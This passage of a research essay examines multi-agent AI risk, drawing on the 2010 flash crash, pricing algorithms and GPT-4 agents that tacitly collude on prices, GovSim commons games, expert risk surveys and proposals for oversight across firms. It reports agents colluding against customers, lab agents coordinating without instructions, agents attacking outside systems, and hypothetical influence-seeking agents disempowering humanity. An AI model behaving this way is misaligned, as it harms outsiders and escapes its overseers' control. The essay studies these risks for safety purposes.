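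Sarao's orders probably mattered little. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini order to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. They found that order imbalances as far from the market price as most of Sarao's false orders had almost no effect on what happened next. They thought it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the regulators' account of a large sale in an already unsettled market. They could not rule him out completely, because nobody outside the trading firms knew what signals the firms' programs used. Even if the crash would not have happened without him, they argue, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

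The fund's order is a better explanation, but its size alone doesn't account for the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used about 400,000 orders in ordinary US shares to estimate how far a large sale should move prices. Their formula predicts that the fund's sale would lower the market by 0.61%. The market fell by 5.12%, so the size of the order explains about 12% of the fall.

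Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula does not account for how quickly someone sells, and the fund sold very quickly, so it would be wrong to attribute the other 88% to interacting algorithms. The formula also makes large errors in other cases. For the crash of 1929, it predicts a fall of 46%, but the actual fall was 25%. Three days after the crash of October 1987, large sell orders that the press attributed to George Soros pushed the futures market down 22%, against a prediction of 6%, and prices recovered within minutes. High-frequency trading did not exist then, so sudden selling can cause a short crash without it.

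Part of the fall does seem to have come purely from how the traders interacted. The fast traders raised the volume, the fund's program responded by selling faster, and neither was designed with the other in mind. The firms that stopped trading individual shares were also reacting to one another's absence. A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, offers suggestive evidence of another such effect, a breakdown of the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to people who trade on what companies are worth, so no single trader's conduct determines it.

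CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said after the official report that "there was no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010). This is fair if he meant that no one party caused the whole crash. But one firm's settings triggered it, and that firm could have chosen different ones, so the crash is a weaker example of a harm that no one is responsible for than it first appears. In that respect it resembles the case of Group A and Group B.

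The crash is also weak evidence about AI that serves its owner well. The fund's program followed its settings exactly, but the fund surely didn't want to sell into a collapsing market. Menkveld and Yueshen conclude that such a crash can be extremely costly for a large seller. A competent human broker would have stopped and called the client. Christiano could therefore say that the program failed its owner, and that a better one would have prevented most of the damage.

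### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software gives a cleaner test because its owners get what they want and the harm falls on other people. Competing companies would all earn more if they kept prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others and take their customers. Human managers sometimes avoid this by secretly agreeing to keep prices high, which is illegal. Economists wanted to know whether software could keep prices high without an agreement.

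Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs compete in a simulated market using Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. In every round, each program chose one of fifteen prices. It kept updating its estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given what both programs had charged in the previous round. At first it often chose at random, and later it mostly chose the price with the highest estimate. The researchers gave the programs no information about the market or about cooperation, and the programs could not communicate.

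Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit the programs earned, π_N is the profit from ordinary competition and π_M is the profit the companies would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion. In most versions of the experiment the gain was between 70% and 90%. If competition would earn each company $100 and monopoly $200, for example, the programs would earn $170 to $190. In the main version it was 85% with two companies, 64% with three and 56% with four.

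The programs had learned to respond to price cuts the way a human cartel punishes a member that cheats, rather than simply failing to learn how to compete. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in the next round, which made the first cut unprofitable. Both prices then went back up over several rounds.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and real markets are much messier. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore studied German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps and more quickly after a competitor changed its own. A station is more likely to adopt the software when its brand's headquarters does,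 and they used this to separate the software's effect from other reasons a station might change.

Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at the stations that adopted the software, but only if they had a competitor nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both adopted it. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other, though the researchers inferred which stations used the software and could not see how it worked.

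Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two agents based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and sales and could write notes for itself to use later, but could not send messages to the other. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents still charged well above the competitive price, and their notes often discussed avoiding a price war. They charged more when the instructions put extra stress on profit than when the instructions pointed out that lower prices usually bring more sales, so a small change of wording that a manager might never think about affected how much customers paid.

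Together, these studies show that systems can follow their owners' instructions and still harm outsiders through the way they respond to one another, which supports Critch's claim that obedience is not enough. But the harm is limited, because a company that charges more than the monopoly price loses so many customers that its profit falls. The owners also gain, whereas in the production web they die too. Christiano and Shulman's argument is about the production web, where a trustworthy system would have every reason to warn its owner.

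### Agents that share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents live off a common resource for up to twelve months, and all of them lose if the group fails. Depending on the version, the agents fish in the same lake, graze sheep on the same pasture, or own factories on the same river, where each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. They alternate between deciding how much to take and discussing what to do.

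In the fishing version, the lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. The five agents can therefore take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. If each takes 11 tons instead, the stock falls to 90 tons, then 70, then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month. Each agent ends up with 39 tons, but would have had 120 tons by the end of the year if all five had kept to 10 tons a month. The lake also empties in the fourth month if four agents take 10 tons each and one takes 15.

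In 2024, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt told each one how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. That prompt only gave them information, which suggests that many of the agents had failed to work out the consequences of their own choices. An owner who wanted a good catch over the whole year would not have wanted an agent to empty the lake in April, so these were mostly failures of ability, which better models might not repeat.

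*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. This also supports the view that the danger will shrink as AI improves, at least in a game where cooperation benefits everyone.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a newer version of the game, in which five agents write and vote on rules for their fishery and the simulation carries out the rules they adopt. In the first of three settings, fish are plentiful. In the second, there are just enough for all five agents to survive, and in the third, fishing alone can't support all five. Letting the agents govern themselves raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but this advantage disappeared in the third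 setting.

The last result is limited evidence, because no fishing rule could have saved everyone in a lake with too few fish. But it fits the history of the ozone and carbon treaties, in which governments agreed much more easily when compliance cost them little. If slowing AI means that some companies or countries must lose, evidence that agents cooperate when resources are plentiful is not very reassuring.

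Research on these games also lags behind model releases. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in late 2024 or the first half of 2025. Every team consisted of copies of one model, which makes the results easier to interpret. But a real economy mixes careful and careless systems, and one agent that takes 15 tons is enough to ruin the lake.

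The basic game also leaves out the people an agent works for. An agent can urge the other fishers to take less, but it has no owner to warn and nobody who could order it to stop. Christiano and Shulman's reply to Critch depends on agents warning their owners.

Outside such games, agents have sometimes cooperated when nobody wanted them to. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, describes agents in training and testing at leading AI laboratories that were each supposed to work alone but found one another and began working together without explicit instructions. Agents that pass a safety test separately might therefore behave differently once they can reach one another.

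### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures by what the agents want and whether they cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together, as when two cars trying to avoid a collision swerve the same way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperating would have left them all better off, as when everyone overfishes a lake. In collusion, agents cooperate when people would rather they didn't, as the pricing programs did. The flash crash doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, since the traders had different goals and weren't supposed to cooperate.

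It is easier to place among the seven risk factors that the same work describes, which are conditions that make such failures more likely:

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things or can hide what they know | Each hospital's agent knows its own antibiotic orders but not the others' |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through the connections between agents | One mistaken notice from a wholesaler reaches hundreds of agents |
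| Selection pressures | Competition or training rewards some kinds of behavior over others | Companies replace a cautious agent with one that earns more |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop that is hard to control | The fund's program sells faster because other traders are trading faster |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or make threats they can't take back | Two states automate their retaliation |
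| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Narrow agents together do work that none could do alone |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new openings for attackers | An attacker divides a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces |

Common ownership doesn't remove these problems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider only agents owned and set up by a single organization. They still warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six kinds of failure. For example, an unreliable agent can pass its errors on to the rest, agents can misunderstand one another or talk in circles, and agents can agree with a mistake instead of checking it. An agent can also make wrong assumptions about what another knows, or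 pursue its own department's target at the organization's expense.

The sixth is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models all fail in the same way. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two of those models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, two independent models that both got it wrong would agree only a third of the time. Similar training doesn't explain all of the difference, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, including those from different companies. Using one leading model to check another may therefore catch fewer errors than people expect.

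If agents with one owner can fail as a group, as Reid and colleagues' work suggests, then a failure of interaction is not enough to put a case in Type 1a, because that owner would count as the creator. The agents must also have separate owners.

### From market failure to extinction

None of these harms came close to threatening humanity. The flash crash lasted less than half an hour, and more than 98% of shares traded within 10% of their earlier price. After the market closed, the exchanges canceled the trades made at absurd prices. Regulators announced automatic trading pauses for individual large-company shares within weeks, before they had finished explaining what went wrong. German drivers paid more for gasoline, and the fish in GovSim were simulated.

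The crash was also unusually easy to reverse. The companies behind the shares were worth about as much at 2:46 as at 2:40, so very low prices attracted buyers as soon as people trusted the data again. No similar process would restore farmland or drinking water. Regulators used the 2010 crash to design a better safeguard, but people couldn't do the same after an existential disaster, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls for preventing such disasters instead of reacting to them.

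Gradual harm may be a better model than a sudden crash. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the academic literature and concluded that harms to whole societies usually build up over time and rarely have a single source. In that respect, the slow rise in gasoline margins resembles gradual disempowerment more than the flash crash does. But the drivers could still change the law, buy electric cars or vote for a government that would break up the gasoline companies. None of the evidence includes a case in which people recognized the harm, wanted to end it and had lost the power to do so.

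An experiment could test part of this. Researchers could give each agent in a shared-resource game a human owner who would lose real money if the resource collapsed and who could overrule the agent at any time. The agents would forecast the result and report it honestly. To imitate competition, the agents that took the most in each round would get a larger fleet in the next, which GovSim's fishers can't do. If collapses became rare as the models improved, that would support Christiano and Shulman's view. If owners kept choosing to overfish despite clear and correct warnings because they feared falling behind, that would support Critch and Kulveit's view, though only on a small scale.

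Outside the laboratory, the most informative sign would be a rising cost of shutting systems down. Suppose an industry's automated systems were causing harm that everyone acknowledged, and governments measured each year what it would cost to switch them off for a week. If that cost fell or stayed level, people would still be able to change course. If it rose every year while attempts to limit the harm kept failing, the industry would be following the path Critch describes, even if it were still very far from killing anyone.

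## How much weight the risk deserves and what it asks for

Until governments measure what it would cost to switch off automated industries, estimates of this risk have to rely on people's judgment. Two surveys of experts come closest to such an estimate. Neither asked about catastrophes with no identifiable creator, but both covered overlapping dangers.

### What researchers expected in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 specialists in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The researchers asked them to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability that each of five scenarios, or some other one, had occurred. The answers therefore don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

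Two of the scenarios came from *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by Christiano. The right-hand column below applies Critch and Krueger's test to each scenario and was not part of the survey.

| Scenario | What happens | Could it lack a single creator? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Rarely, since one system usually has one maker |
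| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, take it from humanity | Yes, if they come from several companies |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Yes, for the same reason |
| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Sometimes, if rival systems escalate it together |
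| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Rarely |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed a great deal. For every option, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* did not list uncoordinated development as an option, although Critch and Krueger had named it that year. The 20% for "other" isn't an estimate of it, because respondents had many different scenarios in mind, most of which nobody had publicly described. The survey also defined an existential catastrophe due to AI very broadly. In the comments under it, one of its authors confirmed that the definition was meant to include a nuclear war that better AI would have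 prevented, and admitted that respondents might not have read it that way.

The results are most useful as a record of how opinion was changing. In 2020, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario since entering the field. When Clarke and colleagues published the results in June 2021, they pointed to Critch's and Christiano's new stories as examples of the work needed.

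### The expert study of 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

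Each expert rated only the risks they knew something about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Under the first assumption, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

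| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and experts' estimate of its chance of catastrophe fell by about ten points with precautions. The drop could mean that experts think racing is fairly easy to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues warn that it could also mean only that the estimate started high and had more room to fall.

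"Multi-agent risks", such as collusion or failures that spread from one agent to the next, did not rank among the five most severe, so their average severity was at most 3.44, the score of the fifth-ranked risk. Experts put the chance that these risks would cause a catastrophe, even with precautions, between 5% and 10%.

Neither of these risks is the same as uncoordinated development, since racing companies and the owners of interacting agents may be easy to identify.

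The percentages are also a poor guide to existential risk, because the threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 3% this century. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts.

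The experts rated each group's responsibility for addressing each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts judged members of the public affected by AI to be the most vulnerable, but mostly gave them a 2 or 3 for responsibility.

Governments build few of these systems, so their high score suggests that the experts were thinking about prevention at least as much as creation. The study can't confirm this, because its single rating combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. The experts also disagreed about actors in the middle of the scale, for example about whether companies that supply computing power should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Better data would not settle this disagreement, because it depends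 on how much responsibility a distant contributor should bear.

Saeri and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility widely can create an "accountability sink", in which nobody takes responsibility for a duty that many people share. Competition could make this worse by weakening developers and governments at the same time, because a careful company falls behind and then has a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

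### One catastrophe, several labels

No survey estimates the risk from uncoordinated development alone, and a better survey of the same kind would not do so either. Suppose that several companies race to sell AI agents that run businesses. To keep up, each company cuts its testing short and doesn't notice that its agents have learned to seek slightly more influence than their owners want. Thousands of businesses connect these agents to one another. Within a few years the agents control most of the world's land and electricity, people cannot get them back, and humanity dies out.

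In Critch and Russell's decision tree, this is a case of diffusion of responsibility, because no unified group created the agents. That branch has no further questions, so the agents' misalignment doesn't affect the classification.

Respondents to the 2020 survey would have put the same catastrophe under part 2 of *What Failure Looks Like*, because it involves several AIs that accidentally learned to seek influence. They would have had no reason to ask who made the AIs. In the 2026 study, it could raise the scores for misalignment, competitive dynamics and multi-agent risks. This overlap is one reason why nobody can add those scores, since eighteen risks of more than 10% each would come to over 180%.

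An invented example shows how much the order of the questions matters. Suppose that of 100 possible catastrophes, 60 involve misaligned systems, 40 have no single creator, and 30 have both features.

| Category | If the analyst asks about the creator first | If the analyst asks about misalignment first |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiable creator | 40 | 10 |
| Misalignment | 30 | 60 |
| Other | 30 | 30 |

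The share of catastrophes with no identifiable creator falls from 40% to 10%, although the catastrophes are the same. Two people who agree about everything that could happen can therefore give very different figures for this risk. Critch's own estimate of 50% for industrial dehumanization has the same problem, because some of the catastrophes it covers could also count as misalignment or willful indifference.

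Researchers could avoid this by asking about each feature separately, so that one catastrophe could count under several headings. An estimate of how much a particular measure would reduce the total risk would be even more useful to someone deciding what to do. An oversight body that could prevent 20 of the 100 catastrophes would be equally valuable whichever heading they came under.

### What proponents ask for

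Critch and Krueger want assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination. These assessments would have to be selective, because a thousand public components can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and nobody could test them all. An assessor could start with the most widely used systems, work out which abilities each one lacks, and watch for new components that supply them. In the example of Group A and Group B, the assessor would need to know, before Group B released its algorithm, which abilities Group A's platform lacked.

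The assessor would need to see an algorithm before its release, and someone would need the power to delay that release. Publishing the assessor's findings could show an attacker which pieces to combine, so the assessor would have to keep some findings secret.

Critch and Russell describe three problems to solve. The regulatory problem is that governments will eventually have to regulate algorithms as they do food and drugs. A little lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but many such meals do, so regulators have to test food and keep records instead of waiting for complaints. Similarly, companies could be required to account for their use of computing power as they do for money. Critch and Russell cite a proposal that Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND, made to the US Senate in 2023. It would require companies to report, among other things, computing clusters of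 more than 1,000 AI chips and models of more than 100 billion parameters. These thresholds would cover the largest projects, but probably none of the fifty vendors in the antibiotic shortage.

Audits of individual companies cannot reveal harm that comes from their interactions. So one or more institutions would need to monitor computing and communications around the world and check whether humanity could still shut down or redirect what Critch and Russell call the "algorithmic economy". They leave open whether these institutions should be government agencies, an international organization or a professional standards body. The information might even go to the whole public.

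Nobody yet has the technical knowledge to do this work, which would draw on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. Critch and Russell suggest starting by mapping an economy with a diagramming language such as UML, which engineers use to map the parts of a computer system.

Such a map could reveal a production web early. Suppose mines need machines and electricity, power plants need machines and fuel from the mines, and machine factories need metal and electricity. Each industry gets everything it needs from the other two, so once all three were fully automated, they could keep running without people. If the factories still depended on repair shops with human staff, the industries would still need people, who would keep some bargaining power. An overseer could count each year how many such dependencies on people remained.

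In their discussion of unexpectedly large impacts, Critch and Russell also propose that an AI system should behave more cautiously when many copies of it are running. This would help with uncoordinated development too. A program that suggests a lunchtime walk in Central Park gives one person good advice, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park. Likewise, if each hospital's agent had known that several hundred others were reading the same notice, it could have ordered a week's supply of antibiotics instead of six months'. Because the agents came from fifty vendors, they could have known this only if competitors had shared the information.

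### Does anyone see across firms?

All these requests depend on someone being able to see what different companies' systems do together. Several arrangements from late 2026 make this partly possible.

| Arrangement | Who examines the AI systems? | Does anyone see across firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside research groups | Partly: one group works in both |
| White House agreement with six companies | Auditors the companies hire | Possibly, if the companies report incidents fully |
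| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independent verification organizations | Possibly, through a new federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent verification organizations | Possibly, through a regulator that approves each release |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Probably, among the leading developers |

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. METR could therefore notice if agents from both companies had learned the same bad habit. But its job is to assess each company, and both companies can remove some confidential material from its reports. METR might be unable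 to publicly describe a danger that came from combining one company's secret with the other's.

The US government could in principle see more. In October, President Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported. The task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

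A task force that received reports from all six companies could look for patterns that no single company could see. But the agreement is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. Incident reports also cover only what a company has noticed, and each of fifty vendors might see a normal day's orders and have nothing to report.

Congress has three serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had already argued for independent monitors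 inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to passing the test. Its evaluators would all work for the government, so they could compare what they found at different companies, and they would test models even before companies used them internally. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve. A press release from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), one of the Act's sponsors, says it would require companies to report incidents and would impose civil penalties for violations.

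The SAFE AI Act might take effect too late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to have replaced the best human AI researchers by then.

All three bills also focus on developers of the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act whose duties depended on the developer's size. This approach spares small companies a heavy burden, but it could also leave out Group B and all fifty vendors. Evaluators might test the model inside an ordering agent without seeing several hundred of those agents order the same drug.

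The European Commission's power to evaluate models gives it some view across firms, but like the proposed American regulators, it would mainly examine one model at a time.

No international body appears to have the mandate that Critch and Russell describe. The United Nations set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, but its task is to summarize existing research, and it has no power to inspect companies. This is a serious gap because a dangerous combination could include one component from California and another from Beijing. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 2026 expert study, also says that if one country regulates dangerous AI and others do not, the whole world may still be at risk.

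### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

A body that monitored the world's algorithms would need a lot of money and skilled people, and both are limited. Someone who agrees with Christiano or Davidson could argue that the same people would do more good by working on intent alignment. Suppose the risk from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power is 20%, and the risk of losing human influence despite solved alignment is one-tenth of that, as Davidson guesses, or 2%. A program that removed one-twentieth of the larger risk would lower the total by one percentage point, and a program aimed at the smaller risk would have to halve it to do as well.

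This calculation probably undervalues oversight across companies. A body that detected misaligned systems from several companies acting together would reduce part of the 20% as well as the 2%. Critch's point that companies will work on alignment anyway also favors oversight.

Others want to hold the leading companies to account. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced AI. This is sensible when the agents belong to one company, like the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems, because that company can fix its agents and the government knows which company to regulate.

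The 2026 expert study partly supports this approach. A single model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce all these dangers at once. Saeri and colleagues argue that action by the businesses and people who use a model would often come too late or be too small. But they do not think safeguards on models can deal with dangers that come from the structure of markets, for which they point to competition policy and labor protections.

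Work on cooperation and work on alignment may also prevent some of the same catastrophes. One reader of the 2020 survey used its results to estimate that work on cooperation was about half as valuable as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this estimate, because the scenarios overlapped and better cooperation could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful than comparing whole fields.

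Some ways to monitor risk across firms would need few resources and take almost nobody away from alignment research. METR already works inside two leading companies, which could let it compare its findings from each and warn both in confidence. A regulator that already receives incident reports could employ a few analysts to look for connections between the reports.

Testing combinations of public components would cost more, but assessors could begin with the few dozen most widely used systems. A worldwide record of computing activity would be far more expensive and would create a new danger, because whoever controlled it would know what every rival was building.
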